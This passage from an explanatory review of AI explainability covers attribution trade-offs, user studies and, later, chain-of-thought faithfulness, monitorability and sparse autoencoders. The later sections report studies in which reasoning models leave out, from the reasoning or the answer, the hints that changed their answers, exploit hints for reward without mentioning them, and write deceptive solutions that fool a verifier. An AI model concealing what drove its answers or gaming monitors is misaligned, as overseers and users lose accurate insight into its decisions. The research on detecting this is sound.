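SmoothGrad has a setting, δ, for how far it shifts the input before averaging the gradients. For the sum of cubes, raising δ made explanations less faithful but not more stable, although users might expect it to do both. This happens because the gradient of x³ is 3x², and random shifts with a standard deviation of δ raise its average to 3x² + 3δ². With δ = 1, the gradients at x = 1 and x = 2 change from 3 and 12 to 6 and 15, so both are wrong by 3 and the difference between them stays the same. For the exponential function, the same setting multiplies every gradient by about 1.65, which makes the gradients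 less accurate and increases the differences between them. In the experiment, too, raising δ could make explanations of this function both less faithful and less stable.

LIME and SmoothGrad each produce a balance between the properties that nobody chose, and their settings don't reliably control it. SHAP has no comparable setting and gives a single explanation, which was not the best compromise for every formula. On a photo, SmoothGrad traded faithfulness against continuity but did not improve smoothness. A user who calls a heatmap "noisy" might mean that it lacks continuity or that it lacks smoothness, and the optimization method can adjust the two separately.

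The comparison favors the new method, because the researchers scored all methods on the losses that theirs minimizes. In the main experiments, they also treated every pair of inputs as equally similar, however far apart. Their continuity loss therefore rewarded a single explanation for the whole model, whereas the usual continuity tests compare only close neighbors. The method was very fast on small inputs, but the researchers say it doesn't yet scale well to large ones.

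The experiments show that an engineer can get the balance they ask for between accuracy, stability and size. Because the explanations weren't tested on people, we don't know from these experiments which balance helps them.

### Who sets the weights

Tadesse and colleagues want users to set the weights according to their task. In practice, the company that runs the model may set them, and its interests may differ from those of the people who read the explanations.

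Suppose the third feature in the first example, with an attribution of 0.1, is an applicant's gender. Any λ above 0.01 removes it from the explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani had to instruct their algorithm to leave out race and gender, but here a general preference for short explanations has the same effect. A company could hide a small amount of discrimination this way, or miss it in its own model.

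If readers choose the balance themselves, they may settle on the version that confirms what they already believe, as with the slider for the number of highlighted words. It would help to fix the weights before anyone sees the explanations and to report the remaining error alongside them. But the engineer would still need evidence about which property matters for which task.

### Simulated users, then real ones

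In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) began with simulated users to get such evidence without testing every combination on people. Each simulated user was a small decision tree, which reaches an answer through at most two yes-or-no questions in a row. It learned a task from ten examples with explanations and correct answers. One version simulated limited attention by adding up the effects of only the two largest attributions.

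The researchers compared four kinds of explanation, each as faithful as its constraints allowed. The first had no constraints, the second had to be short, the third had to be stable, and the fourth had to be both short and stable. The researchers tried these explanations on three tasks and three artificial AI functions, then chose four promising combinations to test on people.

They recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. That left 7 to 13 people for each kind of explanation in each test. As in the experiment by Lage and colleagues, the questions were about aliens. Participants studied 10 cases and then answered 30 questions.

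| Task | Best in the simulation | Result for all participants | Result for the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a forbidden feature influenced the decision | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three | Faithful beat the other three |
| Say whether the output would rise or fall if one feature changed | Stable | Stable beat only short | Stable beat the other three |
| Predict the output | Faithful and short, about equally | Faithful beat the explanation that was both short and stable | Faithful beat both kinds of stable explanation |
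| Predict the output under time pressure | Short | No significant differences | Short beat faithful |

The first result is the most certain. The forbidden feature often had a small attribution, such as 0.05, so a short explanation could leave it out. An auditor looking for improper features should therefore give size little or no weight.

The second result also makes sense, because the AI function in that task followed a steady trend with small waves on top. A faithful explanation described the current wave, which might be falling while the trend was rising. A stable explanation described the trend, which is more useful for predicting the effect of a large change. However, some participants with stable explanations did well by ignoring them and working out the trend from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that unchanging explanations may have been easier to ignore.

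The simulation predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Only 7 held when all participants were counted, and 13 held for the higher-scoring half of each group. None was significantly reversed. The results for the higher-scoring half are weak evidence, because the researchers selected these participants by their scores and were left with about five per group. The researchers also favored test questions on which the simulated users had succeeded with the best explanation and failed with the others, so the differences would probably be smaller with ordinary questions.

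This study found no significant difference between stable and faithful explanations across all participants, though Tadesse and colleagues cite it for the claim that people reason about changes better with stable ones. The study supports using simulations to decide what to test on people, but it doesn't yet justify setting weights from a simulation alone.

### Faithful or complete explanations of a music recommender

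*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) varied the faithfulness and completeness of explanations of a working music recommender. The recommender first found people with similar taste to a participant among about 200,000 listeners, then used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the participant would like. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

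The most faithful explanations, which the researchers called the most "sound", described some of the actual trees. Less faithful ones described a single tree that imitated all 100, or a tree that used only one feature. To make explanations more complete, the researchers showed more of the similar listeners and added the system's certainty and an overview of the whole process. They scored understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones.

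| Faithfulness | Completeness | Participants | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust in the explanations |
| Medium | Medium | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | 4 | Scores among the worst, and high perceived effort |
| Low | High | 4 | Second-best average score and the best ratio of perceived benefit to effort, but the three lowest trust ratings |

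Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest version to overwhelm people. The opposite happened, so an engineer can't assume that medium weights are safe. They recommend explanations that are both faithful and complete, and advise giving up some faithfulness before completeness if users find these too much work.

Each group had only four or five people, so these findings are tentative. The scoring may also have favored complete explanations, because people who had read more about the system could make more correct statements about it. The advice to give up faithfulness first would be risky for someone looking for a forbidden feature, because a tree that uses one feature can't show what the other 100 trees do.

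Participants also had trouble judging the explanations they were given. Those with unfaithful but complete explanations rated them as both inaccurate and incomplete. Everyone assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its features. Asking users which property is missing is therefore a poor way to set the weights.

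### Models that are their own explanation

Engineers can sometimes avoid choosing between faithfulness and size by using a model people can read, such as a linear regression with a few features. Subhash and colleagues note that such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent it. This would have helped in the bail experiment, where few participants who saw the model's own rules were willing to deploy it.

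Whether a readable model is available depends on the problem. Nofshin and colleagues imagine a loan system with 100 inputs whose decision is based only on whether the first input is above a threshold, so one sentence can explain it completely. They contrast this system with a table that has a separate output for every combination of the 100 inputs, which no short explanation can describe faithfully.

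One objection to relying on readable models is that a model can be fully visible and still too large to understand, as the eight-feature model of apartment prices seems to have been. The engineer then has to shorten the explanation, so it again differs from the model.

A simpler model may also be less accurate. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and the engineer replaces it with a straight line through the points at x = 1 and x = 1.1. The line has a slope of 2.1 everywhere, so its explanation is exact, short and stable. But at x = 2 it predicts 3.1 instead of 4.

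Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for a middle way in 2018 with self-explaining neural networks. These multiply understandable features by coefficients, as a linear regression does, but the coefficients can change from one input to the next. According to Subhash and colleagues, training minimizes

classification error + λ × instability of the coefficients

The coefficients are part of the model, so users see what it actually computes. But the engineer still has to choose λ, which now determines how much of the model's accuracy to give up for stability.

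The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Nair and colleagues constrained their credit model without making it less accurate on simulated data. But that network still needed a separate explanation, and a fully readable model might not do as well. An engineer can check by training a readable model for the same task and comparing it with the network on new data before deciding how much faithfulness to trade for a shorter explanation.

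## The written reasoning of language models

Engineers shorten an attribution, or replace a model with a simpler one, because people can't read the original. Language models don't have this problem, since they can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. A language model that rated the restaurant review as positive might write, "The reviewer calls the food delicious and finds the price fair." The editor easily understands this, but she can't tell whether the comments about food and price affected the rating. The printout of weights in the pneumonia example had the opposite problem, because it was accurate but unreadable.

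### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer that follows it, while an explanation requested after the answer can't. That explanation may still be true, but only if the model can reconstruct what led to the answer.

A chain of thought written before the answer isn't necessarily faithful, because the model might give the same answer even if the text were different. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can change the decision, since such requests affect how often models answer correctly. The explanation then applies to a decision the model might not have made without the request.

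Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, often called thinking text, and then a separate answer for the user. The answer may also give reasons, which can differ from those in the thinking text.

### The hint test

Nobody can read the true causes of an answer off the model, but a researcher can add a cause and see whether the model reports it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
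2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

disclosure rate = switched cases in which the text mentions the hint / all switched cases

If the model switches on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 texts, the disclosure rate is 40 percent. The other 70 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected the model's answers.

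Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the models' answers with cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct options, and the reasoning texts justified the biased answers on other grounds without mentioning the cues. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The disclosure rate was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space can't explain the omissions.

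Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 498 exam questions. Disclosure rates averaged 69.7 percent and ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Young tested none of the leading commercial models, so these results don't show how often those models disclose hints.

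The rates also depend on how a study determines whether a text mentions the hint. Young used two procedures. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program counted any text containing a keyword such as "professor" as a mention, and three language models judged the remaining texts.

| What the hint claims | Disclosure rate, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords first |
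|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

(The sixth hint only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.)

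A text that names the professor but then argues from chemistry alone passes the keyword search but may fail when Claude Sonnet 4 judges it. This probably explains much of the 43-percentage-point gap for that hint. In Young's figures, the ranking of the models changes between the two procedures, although he considers it stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with one and first with the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

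Comparisons between studies are even less certain. Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39 percent from the year before. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge applied a broader definition. An engineer can therefore learn little from a disclosure rate without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

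Under both procedures, how often models disclose a hint depends on its type. According to Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, models disclosed stolen answers far more often than deference to a professor or to their own earlier choice. Young suggests that training has taught models to flag ethical violations. He also describes a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, which found a larger difference on 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. An engineer who tested only with stolen answers or harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often models disclose hints in general.

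### Hints in the thinking text and in the answer

Users often see the answer but not the thinking text. Young therefore searched both for keywords, and found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and 0 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

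| Mentioned in the thinking text | Mentioned in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

Young describes this gap as suppression. Part of it could instead be explained by his prompt, which told the models to select exactly one option, since a very short answer may give no reasons at all. Either way, in more than half of these cases, an engineer who could read the thinking text could have found the hint, while a user who read only the answer could not.

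### What a missing mention can mean

Some of the switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each hint. An unsure model might change its answer after any small change to the prompt, and sometimes it will land on the hinted option. The test then counts the text as unfaithful although there was nothing to disclose. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask researchers to allow for such variation instead of relying on single runs.

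Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a more basic objection, that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't report everything that happened in the network, so it may leave out the hint and still be right about the reasons it does give.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models: at least 80 percent of the chains of thought left out the hint that had changed the answer. They then tested these chains of thought in two other ways. In the first test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20 percent of the chains in many settings, and for 60 percent in one setting. In the second test, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of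 the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

They also generated 128 responses to each question, to see whether a mention would turn up eventually. Suppose n of the responses switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen texts mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

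where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 10 and c = 2, the chance is 0.2 for one text and 1 − 56/252 = 0.78 for five. For the hint about the professor, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints in data tags or visual marks, more attempts hardly helped.

This is weak support for the view that the omissions are harmless, because a user normally reads only one text. Even if each text had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one of 16 texts mentions it.

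Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence from analyzing how the hint's influence reaches the answer. Part of it passed through the reasoning text even when the text didn't mention the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write down facts that favor C, and those facts might then lead it to answer C. The text would then be more than a pretext, because it contributed to the answer, but the reader still wouldn't know why the model picked those facts.

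Under the nine properties, an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, but it takes a further test to show that its stated reasons are false. The omission matters to an auditor searching for improper influences even if those reasons are true, because the hint is what she needs to find. The same problem arose when a short attribution left out an applicant's gender.

A high disclosure rate also does not show that a model reports influences that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without using hints, including answers that rest on a plainly illogical step presented as sound. To test whether the models could recognize such steps, the researchers showed the texts to the same models in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step in all 13 of its texts with a confirmed error of this kind, but it also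 flagged 40 of the other 56, which weakens the evidence that it can recognize these errors.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

A tester can also check what an explanation implies about the model's other answers, without planting a cause. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability. It is related to the forward simulation in the experiments with apartments and curves, but here the reader gets the explanation of one answer and predicts the model's answers to other questions.

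In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer the second question.

Having readers predict a model's behavior from its explanation tests both trustworthiness and comprehensibility, because they can predict well only if the explanation matches the model's behavior and they understand it. But when a prediction is wrong, the test doesn't show which condition failed.

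The researchers had a language model write ten altered questions for each explanation in a set of yes-or-no questions. People then decided which answer the explanation implied, or that it implied none. Two measures summarize the results:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

Suppose the explanation implies answers to five of the ten questions, and the model gives the implied answer to four of them. Precision is then 0.8. If all five questions are about pork in Casablanca, generality is low because the questions are similar. Measuring generality is necessary because an explanation could otherwise score well by implying very little.

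For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. Chains of thought were not substantially more precise than explanations requested after the answer, although only a chain of thought could have influenced the answer. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, and the researchers conclude that training a model on people's approval may not make its explanations more accurate.

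Those models are now old, but later experiments also found that self-explanations carry some information. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, report that both people and language models predicted answers to altered questions better when they saw the explanations. The gain depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found gains for every model tested, and its experiments also suggest that a model's explanation of itself contains information an outside observer couldn't have supplied. This counts against the view that self-explanations are only guesses that any reader of the question could make, though it doesn't show that the stated reasons are the real ones.

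The test is harder to apply when the model writes a long text instead of choosing an option, because no reader could predict every word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore asks readers which outputs they consider possible and counts a prediction as correct if the actual output is among them.

Researchers often use language models as the readers because hiring people is expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these readers can bypass the explanations. A language model may know the subject well enough to guess the answer without them. High accuracy then doesn't show that the explanation helped, so the tester also needs to measure the same reader's accuracy without it.

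### Fluent explanations of a game-playing model

Chen, Zhong and colleagues compared precision with plausibility. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores accuracy separately from several qualities that make a text pleasant to read. The benchmark tests systems in which a language model runs explanation tools on another model and writes up the results. These texts explain a different model from the one that wrote them, but they are as fluent as self-explanations.

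The researchers trained three models to play the survival game Crafter, one to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about their behavior, such as why a model makes a pickaxe instead of a sword. To score an explanation, a language model derives five predictions from it in the form "if the situation changed in this way, the player would do that". A program makes each change in the game and runs the player, and the share of correct predictions is the simulation accuracy. A language model also rates how informative, relevant and fluent the explanation is.

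| Explanation | Simulation accuracy | Informativeness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of tool results | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with a fixed workflow | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, after reflecting on its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its draft | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

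The language models turned an almost unreadable dashboard into excellent prose, but the prose predicted the player no better than the dashboard did. Someone judging these explanations by readability would have rated the plain language model's texts nearly perfect.

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which splits the draft into separate claims and tests doubtful ones on the player. For example, if the draft claims that the player made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system removes the iron from the game. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the system drops the claim. This method more than doubled simulation accuracy and lowered fluency by only 0.02, so the two groups of properties hardly conflicted here. Only asking the language model to reflect on its draft barely helped.

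The method has an advantage in this comparison, because both it and the benchmark check claims by editing the game. LIME had a similar advantage in tests that delete words. An accuracy of 0.46 is still low. Kim and colleagues warn that this figure isn't the share of true statements in the text, since each explanation leads to its own set of tests and some sets are easier than others.

Checking claims against the model also helped in a medical setting. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026), four language models wrote reports on another model's predictions for patients who lacked some test results. When told which results were missing, the open-weight models acknowledged 88 percent of the missing tests, up from 48 percent. But when the reports stated whether getting a missing test would change the prediction, they were right only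 27 to 41 percent of the time. After a program checked these statements against the prediction model and had the language models correct them, accuracy was 69 percent for the open-weight models and 99.9 percent for a commercial one.

### Legibility and coverage

All these tests treat the text as a claim about the model. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask a more modest question, because they think nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly. Monitorability means that someone who reads a chain of thought can detect when a model is misbehaving. For this, the reasoning has to be on the page and the reader has to be able to follow it. They score two properties from 0 to 4:

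- Legibility is how well a person can follow the text, in the language of the question and without tools.
- Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer the text contains.

Their examples use a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4, for which the model has to find the longest side:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
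| The same in German, after a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Shows every step of arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| States only that it must compute √25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Legibility belongs to comprehensibility. Coverage resembles completeness, but it compares the text with the reasoning that the task requires, not with what the model did. A chain of thought could therefore get perfect scores for a derivation that played no part in the answer. To make this unlikely, Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to tasks they consider too hard to solve without written reasoning. If the model solved such a task, it must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere, and the scores show whether it did so in readable text.

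A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the scores. The researchers checked it by damaging good texts. Encoding a text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered its legibility score, while deleting paragraphs lowered coverage and often left legibility intact. They then scored five reasoning models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle tasks:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
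| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are so close to the maximum that they are little help in judging which model is better. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6 percent, a larger change than any difference in legibility between the models in the table. No study participants read the texts, and a language model may follow a dense derivation more easily than a person would. The scores are probably most useful for noticing a sudden drop in a later version of the same model, the use Emmons and colleagues propose.

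A model can score high here and still have a low disclosure rate in the hint test. Its text can contain a complete argument for C without mentioning the professor who prompted it. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a complement to tests with models that try to hide something.

### How training affects the two groups

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training favors those that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, this training does not directly favor reasoning that people can follow.

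*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) reports that training a model on school mathematics for correct answers alone could make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues countered this with a game between two models. A small "verifier" learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger "prover" learned to write, in a helpful role, correct solutions that the verifier accepted and, in a deceptive role, wrong solutions that fooled it. As training progressed, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful solutions but worse at checking the deceptive ones.

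Later reasoning models showed similar effects. DeepSeek's developers reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning had led to reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. They added a reward for staying in one language, which made the text more readable and the model slightly less accurate. Emmons and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra had decreased.

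Rewarding only the answer doesn't reliably produce faithful reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested such training and concluded that it isn't enough to make the written reasoning matter more to the answer or easier to verify. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that this training raised disclosure rates only modestly before the gains leveled off. When the training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

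Developers could add legibility and coverage to the reward, but Emmons and colleagues advise against it. If they did, a model might learn to write text that scores well whether or not it contains the reasoning the model relies on. A similar problem arose when Dembinsky and colleagues trained heatmaps to match the outlines of clothing, because the heatmaps improved more than the models did.

### Judging explanations by the actions they support

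Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude from such problems that plausibility and faithfulness aren't enough to judge self-explanations by. They think plausibility scores are high partly because models tend to agree with users and so produce explanations that match what users already believe. They also blame the way researchers measure plausibility, which is often to compare the model's explanation with a single one written by a person. People explain the same decision differently, especially in a task such as recognizing hate speech, where they may not even agree on the decision. A reasonable explanation can therefore score low because it differs from the human-written one. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations and taking the rater's expertise into account.

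The main proposal is to judge explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a language model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would compare doctors who have these texts with doctors who don't, measuring the accuracy and speed of their decisions and how often they overrule good advice. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, so there is no evidence yet that explanations chosen this way are better.

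Herrewijnen and colleagues say that actionability complements faithfulness and can't replace it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also want decision-makers to treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of how the model reached its conclusion. These two positions are in tension, because an argument can be good regardless of what caused the model to write it.

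Each position suits a different decision. A doctor who wants to know how ill a patient is can check the model's argument about his age and blood pressure against his records and her own knowledge. If the argument is sound, it helps her even if the model relied on something else. A hospital deciding whether to keep using the model needs to know that it treats asthma as protective, and a sound argument about blood pressure would hide this.

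## Descriptions of a language model's internal activations

A hospital that can't rely on a model's written arguments could examine what the model computes before it writes them. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands long, called an activation. Unlike the weights, which stay the same after training, activations change with the input, so they may show what the model is doing with a particular text.

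An activation is as hard to read as a printout of weights. Looking at its numbers one at a time doesn't help much, because language models seem to represent more features than an activation has numbers, so the features overlap. A feature here is a pattern inside the model, such as "this is about food", not a part of the input. To make activations readable, researchers have rewritten them as short lists of features or as paragraphs of English.

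### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation into a list of features and back again. Its encoder calculates how strongly each of thousands of learned features is present, and "sparse" means that most of these strengths are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction (a list of numbers as long as the activation) by the feature's strength and adds up the results. For the word "delicious" in the restaurant review, the sum might be 5 × "food" + 3 × "praise" + 0.2 × "adjective".

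Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic training loss:

loss = squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction + λ × sum of the feature strengths

This resembles the weighted total that Tadesse and colleagues minimized, except that training also has to find the features. The penalty again removes weak features, so a large enough λ would drop "adjective" from the list.

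The reconstruction error is one measure of faithfulness. Another is how well the language model still works when the tester replaces the activation with its reconstruction. Let H be the model's normal loss when predicting the next token, H* its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ its loss with every number in the activation set to zero:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

If H is 2, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the score is 7.6 / 8 = 0.95. The model's loss has risen by a fifth, but the score is still high because the formula compares the reconstruction with a wiped-out activation, which raises the loss far more. As in the bail experiment, matching the model's outputs doesn't prove that the explanation contains the features the model uses.

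For comprehensibility, the simplest measure is the number of active features, which is a form of compactness. But a short list is useless if nobody can say what its features are. Training doesn't name them, so SAEBench has a language model do it and then scores the descriptions:

1. A language model reads passages that activate the feature, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description.
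2. The tester mixes four passages that activate the feature with ten random ones.
3. Given only the description and the unmarked passages, a language model predicts which ones activate the feature. The score is its accuracy.

This is forward simulation with a feature in place of the whole model and a language model in place of the human participant. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is correct on 10 of the 14 passages, so a useless description could score 71 percent.

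### The frontier of error against sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on two small language models. They set targets from 20 to 640 active features per activation to map the trade-off between error and sparsity. The table shows their results for the largest autoencoders on one of the models, Gemma-2-2B.

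| Active features | Finding |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | Reconstruction quality differs clearly between designs, with one called BatchTopK best and the original design worst |
| 50 to 150 | A reasonable compromise across all the benchmark's measures |
| 100 to 500 | Most designs reconstruct about equally well |
| Over 400 | Best results on two tests of whether different concepts have separate features |

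Allowing fewer active features often made the features easier to describe, but it worsened reconstruction. Sparser features were therefore often more comprehensible, at least to a language model acting as the judge, but less faithful.

A sparser description isn't always clearer, and one reason is what Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature needs both for a text about pigs. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it needs only one. The list of active features is then shorter, but a reader could easily mistake "mammal except pig" for "mammal". In practice the exceptions can be arbitrary, as when a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on 5 percent of them.

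An autoencoder could score perfectly on both reconstruction error and sparsity without providing a useful explanation. With an unlimited number of features, it could have a separate feature for every possible activation and reconstruct each activation exactly using only that feature.

The two groups of properties sometimes improved together. Autoencoders with more features to choose from generally had better reconstructions and better description scores, though absorption got worse for most designs. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, was much better at keeping concepts separate than the designs that reconstructed activations best. Its reconstructions were slightly worse, so an engineer who looked only at error and sparsity would have rejected it.

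Small differences in the description score mean little. Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, tested its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Over five runs on the same autoencoder, the description score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But when Chanin trained four similar autoencoders three times each, differences between training runs and between checkpoints obscured any difference between the four variants. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and the description score wasn't one of them. Two other measures in the benchmark got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

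### Measuring both groups on the same features

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the features that are easiest to understand are also the ones that matter most in the model, which comparing whole autoencoders doesn't show. It covered 200 features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Half were single neurons and half came from a sparse autoencoder.

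To measure faithfulness, they removed a feature from the activation and recorded how much the model's output changed. If h is the activation and v the feature's direction, the activation without the feature is

h − (v·h / v·v) × v

where v·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. With h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), v·h is 4 and v·v is 2, so the result is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). In other tests they added a tiny amount of the feature instead. They also measured the change in output in several ways, for example by the model's loss or by its score for the predicted token.

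To measure readability, Li and colleagues collected the words that activated a feature most and the words it made the model more likely to write, then computed how similar the words in each list were in meaning. One feature responded to "north", "west" and "east" and made "ward" and "bound" more likely. Another responded to "carbohydrates", "musician" and "caution", which have no obvious connection. Li and colleagues also tested a score based on a language model's descriptions, similar to the one in SAEBench.

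They then tested the measures themselves, as Tomsett and colleagues had done for heatmaps. A measure had to give nearly the same scores when repeated, with a correlation of at least 0.9. It also had to agree across J different parts of the data, according to Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the J scores / variance of their total)

Suppose there are two parts, each with a score variance of 1. If the two sets of scores are identical, their total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If they are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. Li and colleagues required at least 0.9 here too.

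Four measures failed because their results varied too much. The description score varied when repeated, and one faithfulness measure and two readability measures based on how often words occur together varied between parts of the data.

Three raters scored the same features to check the readability measures against human judgment. For the words that activate a feature, the best automatic measure had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their ratings, and the description score had one of 0.67. For the words a feature promotes, the correlations were 0.80 for the best measure and only 0.12 for the description score. The score for a description of what activates a feature therefore barely predicts whether people can understand the feature's effect on the output.

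The correlations between faithfulness and readability measures were 0.0 to 0.3, while the faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average. This is good evidence that the two groups measure different things, although it comes mainly from one layer of a tiny model. An engineer who kept only the most readable features would learn little about which ones affect the output. Features from the sparse autoencoder did better on average than single neurons on both faithfulness and readability, so the low correlations don't mean that the two conflict.

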